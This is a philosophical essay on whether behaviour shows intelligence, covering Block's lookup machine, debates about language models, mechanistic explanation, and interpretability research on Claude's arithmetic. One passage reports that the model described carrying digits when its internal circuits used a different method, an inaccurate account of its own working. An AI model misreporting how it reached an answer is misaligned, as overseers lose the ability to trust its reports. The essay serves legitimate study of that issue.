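A person can type only so many sentences in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block imagined a large team, with unlimited time and money, writing down every such conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. The team might keep the replies in character by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A simple machine stores the list. When the judge types sentence A, the machine picks at random from the conversations that begin with A and prints the second sentence, B. When the judge types C, it picks from those that begin A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence, and so on.

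The machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge types. Block's argument then runs:

1. If the capacity for sensible replies is sufficient for intelligence, anything that has it is intelligent.
2. The lookup machine has it.
3. The lookup machine is not intelligent.
4. So the capacity is not sufficient, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

The conclusion is the view that Block called psychologism. The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Block thought the machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", and that if it makes a good pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it. He supported this with the example of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, so in effect they are playing each other. Jones's games are brilliant, but anyone who learns his method will stop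 calling him a genius. Block inferred that the ordinary concept of intelligence already allows that performance can mislead, so he was not giving the word a new meaning.

Jones relies on grandmasters as they play, whereas the programmers have finished their work before the judge arrives. Block drew a similar distinction between his machine and a two-way radio, which only passes on the sensible replies of someone who hears the questions. The machine is a counterexample because it has its own capacity to reply.

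The machine would run out of conversations if the test lasted longer than its programmers expected. Block answered that people have limits too, since few could keep going for ninety years. A defender of the definition may say that people could go on forever if they had unlimited memory and never died or got bored, while the machine could not. Block agreed this is probably true. But to state it, the defender has to separate a person's language-processing mechanism from her memory and motives, and that is a theory about what is inside her.

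### What psychologism rules out

Block thought that a thing could be intelligent without thinking as people do. He imagined Martians who behave just like us, write for our journals and make films that we enjoy. Psychologists from both planets discover that the two species process information differently, as if two engineers had made different choices throughout. For example, one engineer might build a machine that reasons directly in English, and the other a machine that first translates each sentence into a logical notation. Block thought it would be crude chauvinism to conclude from this difference that the Martians were not intelligent.

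Block's argument therefore rules out at least one kind of processing but doesn't require any particular kind. Showing that language models work differently from brains isn't enough to disqualify them, because the Martians' processing also differs from ours. To use Block's argument against language models, a critic has to show that they work too much like the lookup machine.

Block suggested that the machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps to do with general principles of learning and problem solving, and admitted that he couldn't say more. He didn't need to say more to show that the behavioural definition of intelligence is wrong, just as we can reject a definition of life that includes paper clips without having a better one. But if a system applies general methods to some questions and repeats stored text in answer to others, it is hard to say how much repetition would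 stop it from being intelligent.

Block also denied that the intelligence shown by a machine designed by people can only be its designers' intelligence. He thought that if engineers give a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it shows is its own, just as a child's intelligence is her own even though her parents did much to produce it.

### The size of the table

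Suppose a judge asks twenty questions, and each could be any of a million sentences. A complete tree of replies needs

(10⁶)²⁰ = 10¹²⁰ branches

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if each branch used only one atom, the tree would need more atoms than that by the fourteenth question, when it reaches 10⁸⁴ branches. Block's own figures of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and a hundred sentences in an hour give 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. He suggested saving space by holding the test in Basic English, which has only 850 words. But 850 words make more than 600 million three-word strings, and the machine needs a reply to every one, even those that are nonsense.

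The computer scientists Stuart Shieber, in 2007, and Scott Aaronson, in 2011, used this kind of calculation to defend inferences from behaviour. No possible machine could store the table, so a machine that passes a long enough test must produce its replies from something much more compact. A machine with 10¹⁵ bits of memory, about 125 terabytes, would have to cover an average of 10¹⁰⁵ branches per bit, which it could do only by exploiting regularities in the conversations. Shieber compared the test to an interactive proof, which convinces a questioner of a claim through a series of unpredictable questions that a cheat would be very unlikely to pass. Aaronson stressed how fast the table grows, since each extra question multiplies its size by a million.

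Block considered the objection that his machine was too large to build. He replied that it only had to be logically possible, because he was challenging a definition. If intelligence is defined as the capacity for sensible replies, no conceivable thing could have one without the other. He added that the obstacle to building the machine is physical, not psychological. If matter were infinitely divisible, the machine's whole list of replies might fit inside a head without any change in the laws of human psychology.

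Block also answered people who add the size limit to the definition of intelligence. The AI researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search. Block replied that defining intelligence as responding sensibly without such an explosion puts a condition on internal processing, and so accepts psychologism. The condition is also hard to set. A modest lookup table with some of ELIZA's tricks might qualify if a system only has to postpone the explosion long enough to pass the test, but if it has to avoid the explosion altogether, human minds may not qualify either.

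Block also did not think that compactness guarantees intelligence. He described a computer that calculates what a person would type by tracking every particle in the person's body. It needs no enormous list because it solves the same equations repeatedly. Block thought the computer would be calculating trajectories rather than thinking, but he offered this only as an opinion. This example is much less convincing than the lookup machine, because the computer goes through every step that the person's brain does, and many people would say that it thinks.

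Block's argument succeeds against the definition, but it gives much less reason to doubt that a real machine is intelligent if it has passed a demanding test. Shieber and Aaronson are right that good replies to unpredictable questions are evidence of a general method. The strength of this evidence depends on the questions. Most people who chat with a stranger for five minutes ask where he lives or how his day is going, and a small stock of replies can answer many of these questions. ELIZA was judged human in nearly a quarter of its games in Jones and Bergen's experiment, with almost no stored replies. An interrogator learns more by asking for something that probably nobody has asked for before, such as a limerick about a tax inspector that doesn't contain the letter "s".

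### Replies to the case for language models

Chen and colleagues can treat performance as evidence of intelligence even if Block's definition is false. Several of their critics have asked how good that evidence is when it comes from a machine.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting on Daily Nous, used the lookup table to object to their definition, then questioned the comparison with people. Someone who hears a stranger talk sense also knows that he is human and probably has the same kind of brain as she does. Maudlin compared this to shopping for fruit, where a quick look is enough to recognise real fruit in an ordinary grocer's, but not if the shopper knows that many people have been making convincing fakes. He is right that the same conversation can be weaker evidence about a machine than about a person, but it doesn't follow that it is no evidence at all. When another commenter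 asked whether any performance could persuade him by itself, Maudlin said that it could not. He added that language models prove that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being larger than the universe, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute.

In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) rejects the comparison for a different reason. Scientists don't yet know how the human mind produces behaviour, but they know the operating principle of a language model, the statistical optimisation of token prediction. Vannacci argues that this principle already explains what the model does, so there is no need to suppose that it understands anything. Establishing intelligence would require showing that the known mechanism cannot fully account for the behaviour.

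Nothing made of ordinary matter could meet that standard once people understood how it worked. If neuroscientists explain every word a person says, she will still be intelligent. "Token prediction" also describes the model's task and training more than its procedure, much as saying that the two calculators in the first section show sums leaves open how they add. Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such systems.

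In another reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (the longer version of their response in *Nature*), Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that developers can train models to do well on particular tests, and that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. They cite a comparison of how people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models usually gave a confident answer.

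This finding is evidence against judging intelligence by final answers alone. It is less clearly evidence against judging by behaviour, because holding back is itself a behaviour, and the researchers found the difference by observing it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also take their standard of general intelligence partly from Legg and Hutter, whose definition counts only the rewards an agent receives. Much of their argument is that the tests have been too narrow, a problem that broader tests could address. They say, for instance, that models lack persistent goals, struggle with long tasks and depend heavily on people to set up and check their work. These claims are about the models available when the paper was written and may not hold for newer ones.

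In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) argues that Chen and colleagues' definition doesn't distinguish intelligence from a good imitation, just as defining gold as a yellow metal doesn't distinguish it from pyrite. He takes the essence of intelligence to be the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. In his view, computers only simulate this because they respond to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning. He thinks no improvement in performance would make them intelligent, just as a stage magician's methods could never produce real magic, however convincing the show.

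Feser's point about pyrite is close to Block's, and it is a fair objection to anyone who defines intelligence as good performance. His comparison with magicians assumes more, because everyone agrees that sleight of hand isn't magic, but people disagree about whether the processes inside a language model amount to reasoning. Those processes are also much less well understood than a card trick. Brain cells, too, respond to the physical properties of signals, so Feser needs another reason to think that people can grasp meanings and machines can't.

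Another objection is that the question has no single answer. The blog post *Turing cycles* calls human-level intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so a machine may have it in one sense and not in another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, likewise expect AI systems to be far better than people at some things and far worse at others. A commenter at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) gave an example from the statistician Gary Smith. Asked to draw a possum and label its body parts, the models of the time drew the animal well but labelled its foot "ear". Another commenter thought this was probably an engineering problem that would soon disappear. Even if it does, the example shows why a machine's average performance depends on which tasks are included.

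### Recognising intelligence before explaining it

Coelho Mollo accepts that Block's machine is conceivable but doesn't think it matters. He offers his four behavioural marks of intelligence, described in the first section, as a working guide for scientists rather than a definition, so he expects them to fail in some very contrived cases. Similarly, a field guide that identifies robins by their red breasts is still useful even though a painted wooden robin would fit the description.

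The guide is also insufficient in some real cases. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed, may show none of the four marks. Coelho Mollo says that scientists then have to rely on other considerations, such as whether she belongs to a kind that typically behaves intelligently. Maudlin wanted people to use this sort of background knowledge when they judge machines.

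Once scientists have identified an intelligent system, they can ask how it works. Many assume that it must manipulate internal representations, states that stand for things in the world and guide behaviour accordingly. Coelho Mollo thinks such representations explain only some intelligent behaviour, and only in part. An animal that often faces new kinds of problem may need representations that it can store and recombine, somewhat like words. An animal that is clever only at finding its way may manage with something like a map. Other intelligent behaviour depends partly on landmarks, tools or written notes. Scientists could not discover these differences between intelligent systems if intelligence were defined as requiring a particular kind of representation.

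His marks don't automatically support Chen and colleagues. Language models do well on generality and flexibility, but his marks also require a system to adapt its behaviour appropriately to its past interactions with the world. A model with fixed weights can use what someone told it earlier in a conversation, but it can't use that information in the next conversation unless the surrounding software saves it. The remaining mark requires behaviour that suits goals the system plausibly has, and the previous section showed how hard those goals can be to identify.

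Block's and Coelho Mollo's views are compatible up to this point, since Block refutes a definition of intelligence and Coelho Mollo doesn't offer one. They would disagree about a real machine that showed all four marks for years before engineers found that it used a few clever tricks to choose among a large store of human answers. On Coelho Mollo's account, the machine would still count as intelligent unless scientists found good reason to revise the marks, and the engineers would have discovered how its intelligence worked. Block would attribute the intelligence to the people who supplied the answers.

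## The view that explanation requires a mechanism

In Coelho Mollo's account, we first recognise a system as intelligent and then ask how it works. Philosophers of science known as the new mechanists think the system's behaviour remains unexplained until we know how it works. Carl Craver, David Kaplan and Gualtiero Piccinini have argued for this view in psychology and neuroscience.

Defenders of this view start from cases in which people can predict something without explaining it. The entry on mechanistic explanation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives several. A surveyor can work out a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. A sailor can predict a storm from a falling barometer, but the barometer doesn't cause the storm. Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, adds Ptolemy's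 models, which traced the planets' paths across the sky without explaining them, and the blueprint of a Tinkertoy machine that plays noughts and crosses, which doesn't explain how people play the game.

These examples fail for different reasons. The shadow is an effect of the pole, and the barometer and the storm share a cause. The blueprint describes a real mechanism, but not the one in people's heads. A law can also fail to explain because it only restates what needs explaining. Someone who asks why gases expand when heated and is given the gas law learns how much they expand, but not why. In 2000 the philosopher Robert Cummins made the same complaint about psychology, using the McGurk effect. People who are played "ba" while watching lips form "ga" often report hearing "da". This is a reliable law, but psychologists regard it as something to explain.

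Hours without water make an animal drink, so Skinner's laws describe causes, unlike a barometer, which predicts a storm without causing it. The encyclopedia entry distinguishes explaining something by the causes that led up to it from explaining a system's capacities by its parts and their activities. Reward rates can explain in the first way why a pigeon now favours the left key. But the matching law doesn't explain why pigeons match their pecks to their rewards at all, just as the gas law doesn't explain why gases obey it.

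### The mapping requirement

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned this into a test. A model in neuroscience explains something only if it meets two conditions:

1. Its variables correspond to parts, activities, properties or organisational features of the mechanism that produces the behaviour.
2. The dependencies between its variables correspond to causal relations between those parts.

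A diagram might have one box for a stored table of digit sums, another for carrying, and an arrow between them. It passes the test for calculator A from the first section, because A works that way. It fails for calculator B, which adds in binary, even though it predicts every answer B gives when working properly.

According to *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* (Ross, 2015), Kaplan requires only that at least one variable and one dependency in a model match something in the mechanism, and he allows simplification. But he also holds that a model explains better the more relevant detail it includes.

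A mechanistic explanation therefore has to identify which details are relevant. A language model's weights provide a complete description of its arithmetic, but having them isn't enough to say why the model gave a particular answer. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) finds the mechanists' framework plausible but incomplete for this sort of reason. On this view, mechanists reject models that treat a system as a black box, but they haven't said clearly enough how to divide it into the right parts or how much detail to include.

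### Two fingers and one equation

The mechanists' favourite example of a model that predicts without explaining is one of finger movement. A person wags both index fingers in *anti-phase*, with one bending while the other straightens, and gradually speeds up. At some critical rate the fingers unintentionally switch to moving *in phase*, so that both bend together. Someone who starts in phase does not switch at any speed.

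*A Theoretical Model of Phase Transitions in Human Hand Movements* (1985), by Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz, accounts for this with one variable, φ, which measures how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. In phase, φ is 0. In anti-phase, it is π, or half a cycle. The equation is

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

where a and b are positive numbers. At both 0 and π the right-hand side is zero, so either pattern can continue if nothing disturbs it. To find out what happens after a disturbance, let φ = π + ε, where ε is small. Then sin φ is about −ε and sin 2φ is about 2ε, which gives

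dε/dt ≈ (a − 4b)ε

The disturbance shrinks and the fingers return to anti-phase if 4b is greater than a, but it grows if 4b is less than a. Anti-phase is therefore stable only while b/a exceeds 1/4. The same calculation around φ = 0 gives −(a + 4b)ε, so a disturbance there always shrinks and moving in phase is stable at every speed.

One assumption of the model is that b/a falls as the fingers speed up. When it drops below 1/4, anti-phase becomes unstable, and any small disturbance shifts the fingers into the in-phase pattern. If the person then slows down, anti-phase becomes stable again, but the fingers stay in phase because that pattern has remained stable throughout.

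All this was known before anyone wrote the equation, and Fuchs and Kelso (2009) remark in *Movement Coordination* that a model isn't worth much if it only reproduces what was built into it. But the equation also has consequences that nobody built in. With a at 1 and b at 0.5, a small disturbance to anti-phase halves in about 0.7 units of time, but with b at 0.3 it takes about 3.5 units. So close to the switch, a nudged finger should recover slowly, and the ordinary jitter between the fingers should increase. There would be no particular reason to expect either effect if the brain simply swapped one stored programme for another at a set speed. Kelso, Scholz and Schoner (1988) report in *Dynamics governs switching among pattern* that both effects appeared in experiments.

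### Whether the equation explains the switch

Kaplan and Craver accept that the equation predicts the behaviour well but deny that it explains it. The variable φ is a relation between two moving fingers, not a part of whatever moves them, and the equation doesn't link a or b to anything in the nervous system. In their view, the equation compactly describes behaviour that still needs explaining.

Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein had already argued in 2008 that a model explains well enough if it describes what happens and predicts what would have happened in other circumstances. This standard is more demanding than the mechanists' examples suggest. The equation supports predictions about interventions, which many mechanists themselves use to tell causes from correlates. Speeding up someone's fingers makes them switch, and pushing one finger out of step tests the predicted recovery, whereas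 moving a barometer's needle by hand has no effect on the weather.

But the equation covers only interventions on the movement. It does not predict what would happen if a surgeon cut the fibres joining the two halves of the brain, or if a drug slowed the signals to one hand. So it can explain why the fingers switched at that moment (the speed had passed the critical value) but not why human hands have a critical speed. The equation also does not contain that speed, so an experimenter has to measure it.

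Kaplan and Craver point out that Kelso went on to study how the brain produces the pattern, and they take this as a sign that he saw the need for a mechanism. Lamb and Chemero (2014), in *Structure and Application of Dynamical Models in Cognitive Science*, reply that this misreads his later work. That work models part of the cortex as a continuous sheet of activity, connected to areas that deal with hearing, sensation and movement, and derives the same relative phase at the level of brain activity. Lamb and Chemero argue that nobody can describe the behaviour of either finger, or either region, independently of what it is coupled to, so there are none of the separable parts that a mechanism requires.

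This disagreement is partly about the word "mechanism". Lamb and Chemero restrict it to systems whose parts interact weakly or in simple proportion. Kaplan's lenient version of the test has no such restriction, and a model with an area that receives sounds and an area that drives the fingers seems to pass it. Zednik (2011), in *Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, takes a position between the two, that some dynamical models describe mechanisms. More recently, Słowiński, Al-Ramadhani and Tsaneva-Atanasova (2020), in *Neurologically Motivated Coupling Functions in Models of Motor Coordination*, joined the two oscillators by a rule based on the nervous system, with time delays and cross-talk. They knew from the original equation what a mechanism would have to do, and they looked for the settings at which anti-phase becomes unstable.

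Ross has a better argument against the mapping requirement, based on nerve cells. Neurons with different ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through the cell's membrane, can fire in the same general way. A detailed account of each cell would explain its firing, but a collection of such accounts wouldn't explain why such different cells behave alike. Neuroscientists explain that by reducing the detailed models to a much simpler one and showing that the differences don't affect the general pattern of firing. The simple model explains the similarity because it omits the parts. The argument gives less support to ignoring mechanisms altogether, since the mathematicians needed the detailed models to show which details made no difference.

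### Square pegs and missing parts

In 1975 Hilary Putnam gave an example of an explanation that is better because it leaves out detail. A rigid square peg, 15/16 of an inch on each side, passes through a square hole one inch across but not through a round hole one inch in diameter. It doesn't fit the round hole because its diagonal is 15/16 × √2, or about 1.33 inches. A physicist could in principle derive the same result from the position of every atom in the peg and the board. Putnam thought this derivation would obscure the explanation, because the peg and board could be made of any material that keeps its shape.

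A mechanist can agree with nearly all of this. The peg's width and rigidity are real properties that make it jam, and Kaplan asks only for relevant details. The example shows that an explanation can leave out atomic detail, but not that it can leave out the object's structure.

Psychologists usually stop at an intermediate level too. Cummins called their method *functional analysis*. A theorist explains a complicated capacity by breaking it into simpler ones that amount to the original when exercised in the right order. A child's ability to add long numbers, for instance, might consist of the abilities to recall the sum of two digits, write a digit down and carry. The theorist can then analyse recall in the same way. The analysis doesn't specify where in the brain any of this happens.

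Piccinini and Craver hold that such an analysis is an unfinished description of a mechanism, or *mechanism sketch*. In the post *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, Piccinini calls functional analyses "elliptical mechanistic explanations", meaning that they leave something out. On this view, anyone who claims that the child carries must think that something in her does the carrying, and if nothing does, the analysis is wrong. Piccinini concludes that psychology is not independent of neuroscience, since both describe the same mechanisms.

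The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf accepts that psychological models must be true of something inside the person. In *Integrative Modeling and the Role of Neural Constraints*, he describes them as models of real causes, whose parts a theorist defines by function rather than by material or position. In *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation*, he recognises that a programmer can write a working simulation of vision without believing that the visual system contains the program's steps. But he denies that a model needs a neural map to be complete. *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology* argues that elements form a single system because of how strongly they interact. A bank is one organisation even if its branches are in forty towns. Likewise, a memory system might spread over much of the brain and share tissue with other systems, with boundaries that cut across every part an anatomist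 would recognise.

Barrett (2014), in *Functional analysis and mechanistic explanation*, similarly argues that a psychological explanation can have explanatory force when nobody knows anything about the neurons involved. The history of genetics supports him. Gregor Mendel explained why about a quarter of the second generation of his pea plants had white flowers by supposing that each plant carries two factors for colour and passes on one. He did not know what the factors were made of. The same history also supports Piccinini and Craver, because biologists who later located the factors on chromosomes could explain why some traits tend to be inherited together, contrary to Mendel's laws.

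Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, grants that leaving out a mechanism's structure doesn't make functional analysis a separate kind of explanation. She argues that it differs because it involves the structure of a task, which mechanistic explanation does not. In written addition, for instance, whoever or whatever is adding must work out the carry from one column before finishing the next. If tasks have such a structure independently of any mechanism, functional analysis is a distinct kind of explanation. Marr's first level, which describes the problem a device solves, rests on a similar idea.

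These writers also mean different things by "internal". Kaplan and Craver mean a working part that a scientist could in principle find and alter. Cummins and Weiskopf mean a state or step that helps to produce the behaviour, even if no single piece of tissue corresponds to it. In Putnam's example, the structure that matters, such as the peg's corners, is visible. Chemero gives the boundary of the body no special importance. Fuchs and Kelso note that the finger equation also fits two people who watch each other move, and in that case φ isn't inside either person. Skinner could have accepted φ, because an experimenter can measure it from a film of the fingers.

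### Looking inside artificial networks

Much of this argument, when applied to brains, concerns parts that nobody can yet isolate. Researchers can read every number inside a neural network, but they have difficulty finding the right parts to explain its behaviour.

Single artificial neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look instead for *features*, patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something recognisable. They have found millions of features using *sparse autoencoders*, auxiliary networks trained to describe each state of a model as a combination of a few features from a very long list.

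*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* presents evidence for one feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature was active for pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and descriptions of it in several languages, and its strongest activity occurred only for that bridge. This correlation alone doesn't show that the feature affects the model's output. But when researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, describe a similar intervention on relations between words. Given the word "good", a model produces "bad" if researchers add one pattern to its internal activity, and "bueno" if they add another.

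Features are the kind of part Weiskopf had in mind. A feature has no location of its own, and thousands of features share the same neurons. But researchers can alter a feature and watch the behaviour change, which is what the mechanists require of a part.

Features show what information a model uses, but not the steps by which it uses it. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traces such steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One case is the sum 36 + 59, which the model computes along two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the answer, using features that respond to numbers near 36 and numbers near 60. The other finds the exact last digit, using a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" that leads to "ends in 5". Together, the two results determine the answer. If the estimate narrows it to 88 through 97, for example,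 only 95 ends in 5.

When asked how it got 95, the model described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found no sign that it had used this schoolbook method. It had apparently learned to describe addition from text in which people explain their working, but had learned a different method for doing it. The finding applies to answers given at once. A model that writes out each column before answering may well carry, because the written digits become part of its input.

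To trace the paths, the researchers built a more readable substitute for parts of the network and diagrammed which of its features influenced which others. Because the substitute might work differently from the original, they then intervened in Claude itself. Suppressing a group of features weakened the later features that depended on it in the diagram. When they replaced the last-digit feature with one for a different pair of digits, the last digit of the model's answer changed to match. A feature for 9 + 9, for instance, should give an answer ending in 8.

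Claude 3.5 Haiku is in effect a third calculator, which a shopkeeper could not tell from A or B on easy sums. The account of how it adds meets both of Kaplan and Craver's conditions, at least roughly, and corrects the model's own description of its method. A behavioural test might still have revealed the two paths, because someone who suspected them could look for sums where the estimate goes wrong but the last digit is right.

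The account is also incomplete, because it leaves out what determines which earlier words the model attends to, and the substitute network doesn't reproduce everything the original does. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even when the method works, it explains one answer to one prompt, and they have to find out separately how far the explanation generalises. In this case they found the same last-digit feature active in other settings, such as predicting the next figure in a table.

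Serre and Pavlick's assessment is similarly mixed. They say it is generally accepted that language models represent parts of speech and grammatical relations, and that these representations affect what the models write. They also cite work that has traced circuits, groups of connected components, for arithmetic and for recalling facts. They say researchers still debate whether networks trained only on records of board games encode the rules, and they don't think anyone has shown that Centaur, the model of human choices, has captured a mechanism of human thought. Replacing one black box, the brain, with another of comparable complexity would not be progress.

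Barez and colleagues list unstable features among the method's problems, because training the autoencoder again from a different random start can produce a different set. This is a problem for the view that features are the network's real parts, since a mechanist needs a reason to prefer one way of dividing the network over another. They also report calls for reproducible and falsifiable claims, and warn that a partial or mistaken account of a model's workings can create false confidence in its safety. Interventions reduce this risk but don't remove it. A researcher who changes a feature and gets the expected answer has shown that the feature matters, but the model may have other routes to the same answer that she hasn't found.

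## Whether behaviour can reveal which mechanism produced it

Psychologists can't edit a person's thoughts the way engineers edit a neural network's features, so they usually have to infer the mechanism from behaviour. In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore worked out how much can be inferred this way about a very simple kind of machine with a finite number of internal states. The current state determines what the machine displays, and the current state and the input together determine the next state. An experimenter can choose the inputs and watch the display, but can't look inside the machine.

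Suppose a box has one button and one lamp. The lamp starts off and changes each time an experimenter presses the button. A machine with two states, off and on, each leading to the other, would behave this way. But after ten presses, she can't rule out a machine with eleven states that counts the presses and leaves the lamp off forever after the tenth. An eleventh press would rule that machine out, but not one that leaves the lamp off only after the twentieth. Moore proved that for any finite experiment on a machine, some other machine would have given the same outputs, even though a further experiment could distinguish the two.

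If she knows that the box has at most two states, two presses are enough for her to predict the lamp after every later press. If she sees off, on, off, one state must have the lamp off and the other on, and she has seen where each leads. If the lamp stays off after the first press, she knows that the button will never light it. Either the machine stayed in the same state, or it moved to a second state that also has the lamp off, and there is no third state to reach. She can never find out which happened, because the two machines behave alike forever, as calculators A and B do.

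Moore showed that a limit on the number of states helps in the same way with larger machines, provided that every state can be reached from every other. Otherwise one press might leave the machine unable to return to some of its states. The experimenter can then identify the machine, apart from differences that never affect the display, though the experiment may have to be extremely long. Nobody has a useful limit on the number of states in a brain, so psychologists have to narrow the possibilities by assuming something about the kind of process at work.

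### Searching a short list

Someone who has just memorised the digits 4, 9 and 1 can say almost at once whether 9 was among them. Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, timed people to try to find out whether they check the digits one at a time or all together. Eight students saw lists of one to six digits and, after a two-second pause, a test digit. They pulled one lever if it had been on the list and another if it hadn't, and they chose the wrong lever on only 1.3% of trials.

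The average response took about 397 milliseconds plus 38 for each digit on the list. Sternberg inferred that people compare the test digit with the remembered ones one at a time, at about 38 milliseconds each. In a second experiment people used the same list for 180 trials in a row, and each digit still added about 38 milliseconds.

The times also suggested that people search the whole list even after finding the digit. If they stopped at a match, they would check only about half the list on average when the digit was there, so their "yes" times should rise with list length half as steeply as their "no" times. The two rose about equally for lists of two digits or more. Sternberg pointed out that searching to the end might be faster than pausing after every comparison to see whether it had matched.

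He knew that simultaneous comparisons could also take longer for longer lists, because the person has to wait for the slowest one. But if the comparisons don't affect one another, each extra digit should add less time than the one before. For example, if comparisons average 38 milliseconds and an unfinished one is equally likely to finish at any moment, the slowest takes an average of 38 milliseconds for one digit, 57 for two, 70 for three and 79 for four. The students' times rose too steeply for any process of this kind.

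### How a parallel search can look serial

That argument assumes that a comparison runs as fast alongside five others as it does alone. But comparisons might share a limited mental capacity, as six buckets filled from one hose share its water. Filling the buckets one after another takes the same total time as filling them all at once.

Let each comparison in a serial search finish at rate v, which means that its chance of finishing in any short time dt is v · dt. It then takes 1/v on average, and n comparisons in a row take n/v. In the parallel search, the comparisons still running divide the same capacity v equally. When k of them are running, each finishes at rate v/k, and the chance that one of the k finishes in the next dt is

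k · (v/k) · dt = v · dt

The remaining comparisons then share the capacity that the finished one released, so the next one also finishes at rate v. Both searches therefore consist of n waits with the same distribution, and their total times also have the same distribution, with mean n/v. If 1/v is 38 milliseconds, both take an average of 228 milliseconds for six digits. Running more trials or studying the spread of the times would not distinguish the two searches. If the serial search takes the digits in random order, even a record of when each comparison finished would not distinguish them.

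Several psychologists had noticed such mimicry by the early 1970s. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, complained that many of his colleagues still took a straight line as a sign of serial search, though it mainly shows that capacity is limited. Some of them defended the serial reading as simpler. Townsend replied that simplicity may favour the parallel reading, because in some tasks practice nearly removes the effect of extra items, and it is simpler to suppose that a parallel process has gained capacity than that a serial process has become parallel. He also warned that researchers who call a process serial for convenience tend to forget that they did. A flat line can be much better evidence of parallel search, because a serial search could produce one only by speeding up in proportion to the length of the list.

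### Separating the two by behaviour

In 1995 Townsend and Nozawa published a better test, which keeps the number of items at two. The experimenter makes each item either easy or hard to process, perhaps by printing it brightly or faintly. Suppose an easy item always takes 40 milliseconds and a hard one 60, and people have to finish both before they respond. The total times in milliseconds are:

| | Both easy | One hard | Both hard |
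|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 80 | 100 | 120 |
| Parallel | 40 | 60 | 60 |

In the serial search, the second hard item adds 20 milliseconds, just as the first did. In the parallel search it adds nothing, because the person was already waiting 60 milliseconds for the first hard item. When processing times vary from trial to trial, the second hard item usually adds something in a parallel search too, but less than the first.

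Townsend had already described this comparison of averages in 1990. The 1995 design also uses the whole distribution of times. Let S(t) be the proportion of trials on which the person has not yet responded at time t, and let the letters H and E show whether each item was hard or easy. The experimenter calculates

C(t) = S_HH(t) − S_HE(t) − S_EH(t) + S_EE(t)

At 90 milliseconds in the serial search, only the trials with two easy items have finished, so C is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0, or −1. At 110, only the trials with two hard items are still running, and C is +1. In the parallel search, C is −1 between 40 and 60 milliseconds and zero at all other times. With more realistic, variable times, the serial curve goes below zero and then above it, enclosing equal areas, while the parallel curve never rises above zero. These shapes don't depend on how the times are distributed.

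The design depends on the assumption that making one item harder slows only the processing of that item, which is called *selective influence*. A parallel search can violate this assumption if its comparisons share capacity. Suppose one hose fills two buckets side by side, and harder items are bigger buckets. When a small bucket fills early, its neighbour gets all the water, so the time to fill one bucket depends on the size of both. Filling both takes as long as filling one after the other, so a second big bucket adds as much time as the first. A parallel search that passed on its spare capacity like this would therefore also look serial in the 1995 test. The test rules out parallel searches whose comparisons run independently, but psychologists need other evidence to rule out those that share capacity in this way.

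Townsend and Mario Fific used the design in 2004 on lists of two items. Fific, Van Til and colleagues report in *Diagnosing Short-term Memory Scanning Using The Systems Factorial Technology* that the experiment revealed individual differences in serial and parallel scanning. If people do differ this way, an average over eight students may describe a search that some of them never performed. According to Emory University's *Scanning Short-Term Memory*, Sternberg reviewed the evidence in 2016 and concluded that a serial search of the whole list is still the best explanation.

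### Anderson's indeterminacy argument

John Anderson argued in 1978, during a dispute about mental images, that this kind of difficulty is general. Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler had shown people pairs of drawings of block figures and asked whether both showed the same shape from different angles. People took about a second longer to answer for each extra 60 degrees between the two figures. Some psychologists concluded that people rotate something like a picture in their minds. Others thought that the mind stores only descriptions, such as a list of which blocks touch.

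Anderson pointed out that no experiment tests a way of storing information by itself, because behaviour also depends on what the mind does with the information. Suppose one theory stores a figure as an image i and rotates it with an operation T. A rival theory stores it as a description d = f(i), where f gives every image a description of its own. The rival can then use the operation

T*(d) = f(T(f⁻¹(d)))

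The description theory can imitate the image theory by turning the description back into an image, rotating the image and describing the result. The two theories then predict the same answer in every case. Calculator B could imitate A in the same way, by converting its binary digits to decimal, looking up the sums in a table and converting back. Anderson concluded that behaviour alone cannot settle whether people think in images or descriptions. He thought that physiological evidence might settle it, and that theorists could still prefer the simpler account.

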